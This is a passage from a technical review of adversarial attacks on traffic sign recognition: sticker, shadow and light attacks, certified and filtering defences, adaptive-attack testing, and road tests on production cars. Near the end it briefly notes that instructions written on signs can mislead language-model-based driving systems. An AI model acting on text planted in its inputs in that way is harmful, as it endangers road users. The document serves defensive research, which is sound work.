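The method hides parts of the image behind square masks, arranged so that at least one mask completely covers any possible patch. It certifies an image if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, the image under the mask that covers it is the same as before the attack, so the classifier still gives the correct label. Another mask may leave the patch visible and produce a wrong label, but adding a second mask that covers the patch restores the correct one. This change lets the program identify and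 reject the wrong label.

Traffic signs are a hard case because one mask can hide the only part that distinguishes two signs, such as the digits on 30, 50 and 80 speed limit signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 2,000 GTSRB images, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. With an ordinary ResNet-50, they could certify only 4.8% of the images. *PatchCleanser* reports 89.1% for patches of the same relative size on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of everyday objects. In a smaller network trained in the ordinary way, a single mask over the centre of the sign raised the error rate to 50% or more, and none of the 651 speed limit images passed.

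Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. This raised the certified share for ResNet-50 to 60.0%. Clean accuracy with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

The guarantee does not cover most of the attacks on LISA-CNN described earlier. The art stickers consist of several separate blocks, and a shadow or beam of light can cover much more than 2.4% of the image. Certification also requires 666 classifications per image, and Saxena and colleagues did not test it on LISA.

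### Filters and smoothing

Another remedy is to clean the image before classifying it. JPEG compression and blurring remove fine detail, which helps if the harmful change is finer than the features of the sign, but stickers are often coarser than those features. A 3×3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in the block around it. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine, so it disappears, while a square sticker four pixels wide loses only its corners. In a 32×32 crop, the filter can therefore erase thin lettering and leave the sticker.

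In *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) tested filters as defenses against real stickers. They bought six American signs, applied a separate set of stickers for each of 15 target classes, and photographed all 90 combinations. LISA-CNN mislabelled every one. Local smoothing restored the correct label in none of the photographs, strong JPEG compression in 12, and a median filter in 34, but the median filter also lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by 33 percentage points.

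Zhao and Stamm did better by redrawing small areas of the image from their surroundings. How much better depended on what the defender knew:

- With no knowledge of the attack, they redrew random areas in 100 copies of each image and combined the results. This repaired 41% of the photographs, with almost no loss on unaltered signs.
- If the defender knew how the attacker computed the stickers, and could therefore guess their positions, redrawing repaired 70%.
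- If the defender knew exactly where the stickers were, inverting black and white in those areas repaired 92%.

Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the stickers. The 41% is also probably optimistic, because Zhao and Stamm chose the size and number of the redrawn areas using the same photographs.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested six such methods on four larger backbones trained on LISA. They tested each method against light, shadow and RP2 attacks on every backbone, giving 12 results per method. The changes are in percentage points, relative to the same backbone without the method.

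| Method | Results that got worse | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 7 of 12 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Fewer brightness levels (bit-depth reduction) | 5 of 12 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Median filter | 11 of 12 | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Contrast adjustment (histogram equalisation) | 5 of 12 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 12 of 12 | none | 17.9 |
| Randomised smoothing | 7 of 12 | 9.7 | 60.8 |

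In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' tests, randomised smoothing also cut ResNet-18's accuracy on clean LISA images from 99.3% to 27.6%, whereas Wu and colleagues had lost less than half a percentage point with it. Training probably explains much of this difference, because Wu and colleagues added noise during both training and testing, while MohajerAnsari and colleagues added it only during testing. The other three backbones lost at most 1.1 points, so the loss also depends on the network.

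### LAMDA: training with descriptions of signs

MohajerAnsari and colleagues used the six methods as a comparison for their own, LAMDA (Language-Anchored Model for Direction Alignment), published in August 2026. It makes no assumption about the attack and trains only on clean images. The extra information comes from text:

1. A vision-language model called NVILA looks at training images of each class and describes the sign's shape, colours, border and symbols in one sentence.
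2. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers average these into one description vector per class and make a separate vector from each class name. OpenCLIP's text encoder stays frozen, meaning that training doesn't change its weights.
3. During training, a small extra network called an adapter converts the backbone's image features into a vector of the same length.
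4. Two added losses compare the network's outputs with the text vectors.
5. After training, the researchers discard the adapter and the text vectors. The remaining network is an ordinary classifier and runs as fast as before.

The total loss is

*J*total = *J*class + *λ* · *J*description + *μ* · *J*name

where *J*class is the usual classification loss and the weights *λ* and *μ* are both 1.

The description loss rewards an image vector for being close to the description of its own class and far from the others. If *t* is the image vector, *e*ᵧ the description vector of the correct class *y*, and *τ* a constant that sets how strongly differences count, then

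*J*description = −log [ exp(*t* · *e*ᵧ / *τ*) / Σ (over classes *c*) exp(*t* · *e*꜀ / *τ*) ]

Suppose there are two classes, *τ* is 0.1, and the image's similarity is 0.8 to the right description and 0.6 to the wrong one. The fraction is then 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the similarities were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

The name loss trains the classifier to match a target between 0 and 1 for each class, based on how similar the class's name is to the correct class's name. Ordinary training treats every wrong class as equally wrong. With the name loss, "speed limit 35" would probably get a higher target than "stop" for an image of a "speed limit 25" sign.

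The table gives the accuracy of each backbone on LISA after LAMDA training, with the change from ordinary training in brackets.

| Backbone | Clean | Light | Shadow | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.1% (−0.2) | 50.9% (+2.4) | 66.3% (+4.7) | 55.1% (+3.6) |
| ResNet-34 | 99.4% (+0.9) | 55.5% (+13.2) | 64.8% (+6.5) | 64.6% (+7.9) |
| Swin-T | 99.6% (+0.9) | 52.1% (+11.3) | 65.1% (+4.5) | 55.1% (+2.1) |
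| ViT-B/16 | 99.8% (+1.0) | 44.7% (+1.5) | 70.3% (+10.2) | 46.5% (+2.8) |

LAMDA improved all 12 attack results, which none of the nine methods in the comparison did. The gains ranged from 1.5 to 13.2 points under light attacks, 4.5 to 10.2 under shadow attacks and 2.1 to 7.9 under RP2. The networks still mislabelled between 30% and 55% of the altered images.

A control experiment suggests that the content of the descriptions matters. On GTSRB, LAMDA raised ResNet-18's accuracy under shadow by 12.5 points. With irrelevant text instead, accuracy was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, so the extra loss terms alone do not explain the gain. The control covered only one backbone and one dataset.

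The balance between the losses matters too. Doubling the weights on both added losses made ResNet-18 do worse than it did with ordinary training, both on clean GTSRB images and under light. The researchers chose the weights using the same kinds of attack they report results on, so the gains may be smaller on a new attack.

On the photographs of the "speed limit 35" sign with two printed bars, LAMDA raised correct labels from 6 of 16 to 12 of 16. The 16 cases come from four backbones classifying the same four photographs, so they are far from independent. The improvement is encouraging, but the test covered only one sign and one pattern, and the result could easily be different on another sign.

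### An accuracy above 100%

MohajerAnsari and colleagues report that bit-depth reduction raised ViT-B/16's clean accuracy on LISA by 1.324 points, from 98.854% with ordinary training. They mark this as the largest improvement in its column, but it would bring the accuracy to 100.178%, which is impossible.

Some of the results on GTSRB, the German dataset, also look odd. Eight of the changes listed for histogram equalisation are exactly 0.001 points up or down. One image out of all 51,839 in the dataset accounts for 0.002 points, so one test run could not produce a change that small. LAMDA's clean accuracy on GTSRB also comes to about 99.99% for all four backbones, although two of them started at 96%, and such close agreement between different architectures needs an explanation.

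These oddities are a reason not to rely on small differences, such as the 0.2 points that ResNet-18 lost on clean LISA images or the ranking of two methods less than a point apart. The large gains under attack may still be right, since a misprint or a mix-up between two test runs could explain the impossible entry. The researchers could settle the matter by publishing the number of correctly classified images behind each percentage.

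### Attacks made on another network

The attacks are a larger source of uncertainty because, for LISA, MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed them against LISA-CNN, not the defended backbones. Such transfer attacks can reveal that a defence fails, but a model that withstands them may still fail against attacks computed on it directly.

Suppose 5% of all possible shadows on a sign make a network misclassify it, and a defence changes which shadows do this but not how many. A shadow computed for the old network then causes an error in the new one only about 5% of the time, so the defence appears to give 95% accuracy. But an attacker who tries 100 random shadows on the new network has a 99% chance of finding one that causes an error.

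Raju and Lipasti's tests in *BlurNet* suggest how much the measured robustness of a LISA stop sign classifier can depend on whether the attack targets the defended network. They added a blur filter after the network's first layer, which cut the success rate of stickers computed for the unfiltered network from 90% to 17.5%. Blurring the input image with a filter of the same size reduced the rate only to 67.5%. They also trained a version that learned its own filter of that size, and attacked it directly. The success rate for the most vulnerable target class was 47.5%. Because the learned filter differed from the fixed one, the direct attack may not account for the whole difference between 17.5% and 47.5%.

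An adaptive attack goes further than a direct one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack designed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how it works and is restricted only by the agreed limits on what an attacker may change. The attacker finds what makes existing attacks fail and works around it. For example, bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A standard gradient attack then fails even though harmful changes still exist. An adaptive attacker runs the image through the rounding step as usual but ignores that step when computing the gradient. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

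*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that tests without adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility". But even tests with adaptive attacks can overstate robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen with stronger ones. The new attacks were usually simpler than the originals, but each had to be adjusted to the particular defence, so they conclude that no automatic test can replace this work.

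Raju and Lipasti tested each of their defences with an adaptive attack designed for it, which reversed the ranking of two of them. One penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring first-layer responses. The ordinary direct attack succeeded against it 17.5% of the time, and the adaptive attack at most 20%. The other had looked better under the direct attack, which succeeded 10% of the time, but its robustness dropped by 30% under the adaptive attack. All their defences failed when the attacker could alter every pixel slightly.

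MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on LAMDA to future work. The finished network is an ordinary backbone, so a tester could start by running the existing RP2, shadow and light searches directly on each backbone, with and without LAMDA training. An attacker who knows about LAMDA might also use the description vectors, for example by looking for a sticker that moves a stop sign's image vector towards the description vector for a speed limit sign.

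A certificate shows how far accuracy could fall below the figure measured with a weak attack. Saxena and colleagues' ResNet-50 was 85.7% accurate against patches computed for the undefended version, but its certificate guarantees only 60.0%. Its accuracy against the worst possible patches must lie between those figures. LAMDA has no certified accuracy, so only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy is known.

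### Comparing a sign with older images

In *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) keep the network unchanged and assume that the attacker can alter only the sign's present appearance. A car uses its location to retrieve older Google Street View images of the same sign. The network classifies three of them and the current camera image, and the car uses the majority label.

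They tested this on five American signs, digitally adding shadows chosen to fool LISA-CNN. The network mislabelled all five, with confidences of 78% to 94%. It labelled all 15 older images correctly, so the vote was right for all five signs. A version of LISA-CNN trained on shadows got only two right, even though the shadows had been chosen to fool the original network.

The 100% success rate is weak evidence of robustness to shadows, because the current image can't change the result once the three older images agree. The experiment therefore tests whether LISA-CNN can classify older Street View images, most of which show signs in clear, sunny weather. With 15 correct out of 15, the 95% Wilson interval is 80% to 100%. That interval assumes independent images, but images of the same sign are not independent.

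For the same reason, the method fails when a sign has legitimately changed. If a town lowers a limit from 35 to 25 mph, three older images outvote the new sign and the car gets the old limit. A newly installed sign has no older images. Etim and Szefer suggest issuing a warning in both cases, but a warning doesn't identify the correct label. Attacks may also cause only a small share of the warnings. If 1 sign in 100 has changed since its last Street View image and 1 in 100,000 is under attack, legitimate changes will cause about 1,000 warnings for every attack.

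An adaptive attacker could also wait. A sticker that stays on a sign long enough will appear in the older images too.

### The order of checks for a claimed defence

Carlini and colleagues provide a long checklist for testing defences. The version below adapts it to traffic signs and puts the quickest checks first, so that a weak defence fails early.

1. Write down what the attacker may change, such as one patch covering up to 5% of the sign, and assume that the attacker knows the defence.
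2. Check the published arithmetic. No accuracy can exceed 100%, and no difference in a single test run can be smaller than one image.
3. Compare clean accuracy with and without the defence, class by class, on a test set that shares no tracks with the training set.
4. Try random stickers, shadows and patches of light within the limits. If these cause errors that the designed attack missed, the attack is too weak.
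5. Reuse attacks computed for the undefended network. If many succeed, the defence has already failed.
6. Attack the complete defended system directly, including any filter or vote. Start from several random points, and double the number of steps until the success rate stops rising.
7. Repeat the attack using only the network's outputs. If this works better than the gradient attack, the defence is probably hiding the gradient.
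8. Design an adaptive attack for the part of the defence that seems to do most of the work.
9. Count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack. A network that scores 80% under each of two attacks may survive both on only 60% of the images.
10. Loosen the limits until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If it never does, the attack contains a mistake.
11. Test kinds of change that the training did not include, such as shadows after training on patches.
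12. Photograph several real signs with and without the alteration, from the same positions and in the same light.
13. Publish the code and the trained weights so that other researchers can try to break the defence.

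## Judging what classifier errors mean for a car

A classifier can mislabel a sign without the car doing anything wrong. Before a car brakes or speeds up, other software combines the label with earlier frames, a map and the car's planned route, and in most cars a driver is also watching the road. The software can discard a wrong label, but it can also keep using one after the classifier has started to label the sign correctly.

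### From a label to a manoeuvre

Manufacturers publish little about how their cars process signs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a research system that runs on a small computer in a car. The system runs its detector only every few frames and tracks each sign in between. For each tracked sign, it uses the most frequent of the last five labels. It locks a label that has appeared often enough with a high enough average confidence, and after that only strong contrary evidence can change it.

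On Indian road video, voting and locking raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over labelling each frame separately. But when Mishra and colleagues tested existing sign recognition models on video instead of still images, the models lost 20 to 30 points of mAP, even without an attack.

Locking can also preserve a mistake. The graffiti stickers fooled LISA-CNN at a distance but mostly not at 5 feet, so a system like this one could lock in the wrong label early and still keep it when the car reaches the sign.

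A map provides another check. If the map gives a limit of 25 mph and the classifier returns 65, the software can reject the label. It can't reject every label that conflicts with the map, though, because maps go out of date and roadworks bring temporary limits. The driver can also overrule the car, but has little time to do so if the car brakes suddenly for a sign that doesn't exist.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that self-driving cars must cope with missing stop signs anyway, because signs blow over and some junctions that should have a sign don't. An attacker could also knock the sign down or put a bag over it, which takes less skill than designing stickers that fool the classifier. The argument is weaker for misread signs than for missing or hidden ones, because a stop sign classified as "speed limit 45" gives the car false information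 rather than none.

### The dispute over distance

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered signs posed little danger to a moving car. The car might misread an altered sign at one distance but would read it correctly at most others, so a majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

Researchers printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO, a widely used detector, found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with the most effective of three methods. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the alteration had almost no effect. The researchers also drove a car towards larger printed signs, and the detector mislabelled an altered sign in only two frames of one video.

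However, when Lu and colleagues altered 30 signs to fool a classifier instead of the detector, one of their methods worked better from farther away, probably because its pattern was coarser. With that method, the classifier recognised 70% as many altered signs as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres, but 23% as many at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues had also computed each pattern from a single image, without trying to make it work at several distances.

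In response, the RP2 paper presented patterns designed to work at many distances and angles. In its drive-by tests, LISA-CNN returned the chosen wrong label in most frames. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 photographs and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

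Lu and colleagues attributed this to differences between a detector and a classifier that receives neat crops. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A real detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern appears in a different place each time. Detectors also use the sign's surroundings and process the sign at a higher resolution than 32×32 pixels.

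These are good reasons not to apply LISA-CNN's error rates directly to a car. But the RP2 signs were designed to fool LISA-CNN, so testing them on YOLO was a transfer attack between very different models. The attack's failure did not show that detectors could withstand patterns designed to fool them.

But two months later, three of the same four researchers made stop signs that Faster R-CNN missed or mislabelled (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). The digital versions also fooled YOLO. The changes had to be large and obvious. When the researchers stuck three of the patterns on a real stop sign and drove past, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third worked better, although they note that a tree behind the sign may have helped by reducing the contrast.

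*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) then adapted RP2 to detectors. Outdoors, YOLO v2 failed to recognise the stop sign in 72.5% of frames with a poster and 63.5% with stickers. The same poster, designed for YOLO v2, also fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of frames. Printed patterns can therefore defeat a detector in most frames of a video. However, the researchers tested distances only up to 30 feet and left moving vehicles to later work, so their results do not show that a car would drive through a stop sign.

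### Failures at the wrong distance

A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres (49 feet) to brake to a stop. If it detects a stop sign from farther away than that, classification errors within 30 feet of the sign may come too late to matter.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this in simulation. They put altered stop signs beside a real road, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors detected the signs in each of nine distance ranges. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates, along with software for tracking, planning and control. The car made ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph.

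The attacks had average success rates of 5.2% to 71.2% against the detectors, yet the car never ran the stop sign. In each case the tracker picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance. One attack, for example, reduced YOLO v3's detection rate at 20 to 25 metres from 80.1% to 38.2%. But at 15 to 20 metres the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames, which was early enough to stop from 30 mph.

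The highest success rate, 71.2%, is also misleading. It is the share of frames in which YOLO v2 missed a sign altered with RP2, averaged over the nine distance ranges. But beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 found almost no signs, altered or not. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the pattern accounts for less than 5 percentage points.

The position of the sign also made a difference. When Wang and colleagues copied the original RP2 test, their sign fooled the detector in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet. When they filmed it from a car's lane, the detector missed it in 42% of frames at 4 to 5 metres and in 10% at 5 to 10 metres.

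Wang and colleagues designed a new attack that accounted for the car's speed, its braking distance and the size of the sign at each point of the approach. In simulation, the attack raised the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign by around 70 percentage points.

### Altered signs and production cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman, an automotive electronics company, ran the first test on a production car's sign reader. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, they altered speed limit signs so that a classifier trained on German signs would read a different limit. They had no access to the car's software, so this was a transfer attack.

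The researchers displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television screen and photographed them from different angles. They kept roughly 100 that fooled a second classifier from more than 90% of the viewpoints, then chose a smaller set to print. The car drove past the printed signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. An attack designed for a classifier can therefore succeed against a complete commercial system.

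The 40% applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding selection, so it is a poor guide to how often an average altered sign would fool a car. It also includes an unexpected reaction, in which the sign reader froze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response.

The largest test so far is reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which researchers from the University of California, Irvine presented at a security conference in 2025. They tried published attacks on four car models and two types of sign, for a total of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Every attack was meant to hide the sign from the car.

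The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. Overall success was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The 6.67% equals 2 out of 30, which fits the finding that some attacks were completely reliable against particular functions of particular cars, so the low average does not mean that every car is at low risk.

The original papers mostly measured the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, whereas the car test recorded whether the car never registered the sign during an approach. An attack can hide a sign in half of all frames without ever hiding it for a whole approach, so the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% doesn't mean that commercial sign readers are about eight times as robust as research models.

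According to UC Irvine (2025), the study showed that attacks can hide real signs from some cars and make others detect signs that don't exist. The tests on production cars covered only attacks that hide signs.

### Signs that a car remembers

The researchers found evidence of spatial memorisation in three of the four cars. Once such a car detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, even if a lorry blocks the camera's view for a few seconds. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore prevent the car from detecting it throughout the approach, while a fake sign needs to be detected only once.

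To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to work at every moment at which the car could read the sign. If each of *n* moments has the same chance *p* of success and the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

*pⁿ*

To make a false sign appear, the attack has to work only once, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an attack has an independent 85% chance of succeeding at each of ten moments as a car approaches. If the attack is meant to hide a sign, it hides the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. If it is meant to create a false sign, the false sign appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.15¹⁰, which is more than 99.9999%. Even with a 10% chance at each moment, a false sign would appear at least once in about 65% of approaches.

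The same formula helps explain the low success rate on production cars. An attack with a 51.6% chance of success at each moment, the average in the original papers, would hide a sign through ten independent moments only 0.13% of the time.

A car could take a majority vote over several readings instead of keeping the first one. If each reading has an 85% chance of giving the wrong label, that label wins at least six of ten independent votes 99% of the time. Voting removes occasional errors, but it makes an attack that works in most frames more reliable.

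In practice the moments are not independent, because the attack tends to have the same result across frames of one sign. The table shows how this changes the result when the average success rate stays at 85%. In the middle column, the attack always works in half of all approaches and works 70% of the time at each moment in the other half. In the last column, it works at all ten moments or at none.

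| What the attack must do | Independent moments | Partly linked | Fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a sign at all ten moments | 20% | 51% | 85% |
| Win at least six of ten votes | 99% | 92% | 85% |
| Make a false sign appear once | over 99.9999% | over 99.999% | 85% |

When results are linked from frame to frame, it is therefore easier to hide a sign and less certain that a false sign will succeed. The success formulas in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* multiply the probabilities for each moment as if they were independent, so they probably underestimate how often hiding attacks would succeed. Wang and colleagues' simulation has a similar weakness, because it dropped detections at random within each distance range. On a real road, the same number of missed frames could come in a row, making the tracker more likely to lose the sign.

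In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found evidence that errors in successive frames can be strongly linked. They added realistic weather and lens effects to ten-frame series from GTSRB, the German benchmark, and kept most of the effects constant throughout each series. The classifier was wrong on 7.9% of single images. With voting, it was still wrong 3.69% of the time at the tenth frame. If errors had been independent and equally likely in every frame, a ten-frame vote would have been wrong less than 0.06% of the time.

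These errors occurred under natural conditions, not attacks, so the figures don't apply directly to sticker attacks. But they show that a tester can't estimate a car's error rate by raising a classifier's error rate to the power of the number of frames. The tester has to run whole approaches to a sign and count how many end in a wrong result.

The arithmetic also depends on how many consecutive readings a car needs before it accepts a sign. If it needs three, an attacker must cause three misreadings in a row to make the car accept a false sign, but can hide a real sign as long as the car never reads it correctly three times in a row.

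### A test with false signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested false signs on two production cars. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or logos but that sign recognition systems misread as traffic signs. One car was meant to detect a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "children crossing" sign. Each car drove past ten times per scenario, and a researcher in the back seat saw the target sign appear on the display in 97% of drives.

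Between drives, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. Otherwise, one success could have counted several times. But they don't describe any drives past ordinary pictures of similar size and colour, so the test doesn't show how often these cars mistake harmless street art for a sign.

The three tests on production cars measured different things:

| Test | Cars | Aim of the attack | If the car shows no sign | Result |
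|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | 1 | Make the car read a different speed limit | Failure | About 40% of selected signs succeeded |
| *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* | 4 | Hide a real sign | Success | 6.67% |
| Ma and colleagues | 2 | Make a false sign appear | Failure | 97% of drives succeeded |

The direction of the gap between 6.67% and 97% is consistent with spatial memorisation, but the gap can't confirm that explanation because the attacks, cars and signs also differed. A stronger test would use one car and two attacks, one that hides a sign and one that creates a false sign, that succeed equally often in single frames. It would then compare how often each attack succeeds over whole approaches.

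A car may show a false sign on its display without acting on it. Ma and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car approaching false stop signs. Their own sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older designs never did. They attribute the difference mainly to distance, since the car recognised the older designs too late for them to affect its decisions.

### Conditions the road tests leave out

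When LISA-CNN fails, it gives a sign the wrong label. Only Morgulis and colleagues tested this kind of error on a production car, and they used one car, speed limit signs and software from 2019 or earlier. The four-car test doesn't show what happens when a car detects a stop sign but gives it the wrong label. If the car stores signs in memory, the result could depend on which label it accepts first.

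The four-car test also took place at 5 mph. At that speed, a car takes about 18 seconds to go from 45 metres away from the sign to 4, compared with 3 seconds at 30 mph, so it has six times as long to read the sign. If an attack has the invented 85% chance from before of hiding the sign at each independent moment, going from 10 moments to 60 would reduce its chance of hiding the sign throughout from 20% to 0.006%. The real effect would be smaller because the extra frames would be closely linked, but hiding attacks may still succeed more than 6.67% of the time at normal speeds.

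All three tests took place in daylight, the two most recent on sunny afternoons. None used shadows, projectors or reflected sunlight, the attacks that work best on LISA-CNN without touching the sign. None compared the same car on signs from different countries. Mishra and colleagues drove their system for 55 minutes over 26 km in 2026, but they were testing the speed and temperature of research hardware, not attacking a manufacturer's sign reader.

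In some newer driving systems, a large model plans the car's path directly from camera images, without a separate sign classifier. Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, note that driving systems built on language models often fail to detect small objects such as signs. When they added a separate reader for signs and traffic lights, driving scores in simulation rose by up to 14% and the car committed fewer traffic light and sign violations. Models that can read also have a new weakness, because instructions written on signs can mislead them. According to heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs*, this happened in up to 95% of simulated tests, though the rate varied greatly.

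For these systems, the label may not exist as a separate output, so a tester has to judge the driving itself. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training one on junctions with stop signs. The car must stop and give way in scenes where the sign faces it, but should continue without braking where the sign faces the side street. LISA's annotations record whether a sign belongs to a side road, but LISA-CNN receives only the cropped sign and can't tell the two cases apart. Even if it labelled every stop sign correctly, a car that braked for each one would stop where it had the right of way.
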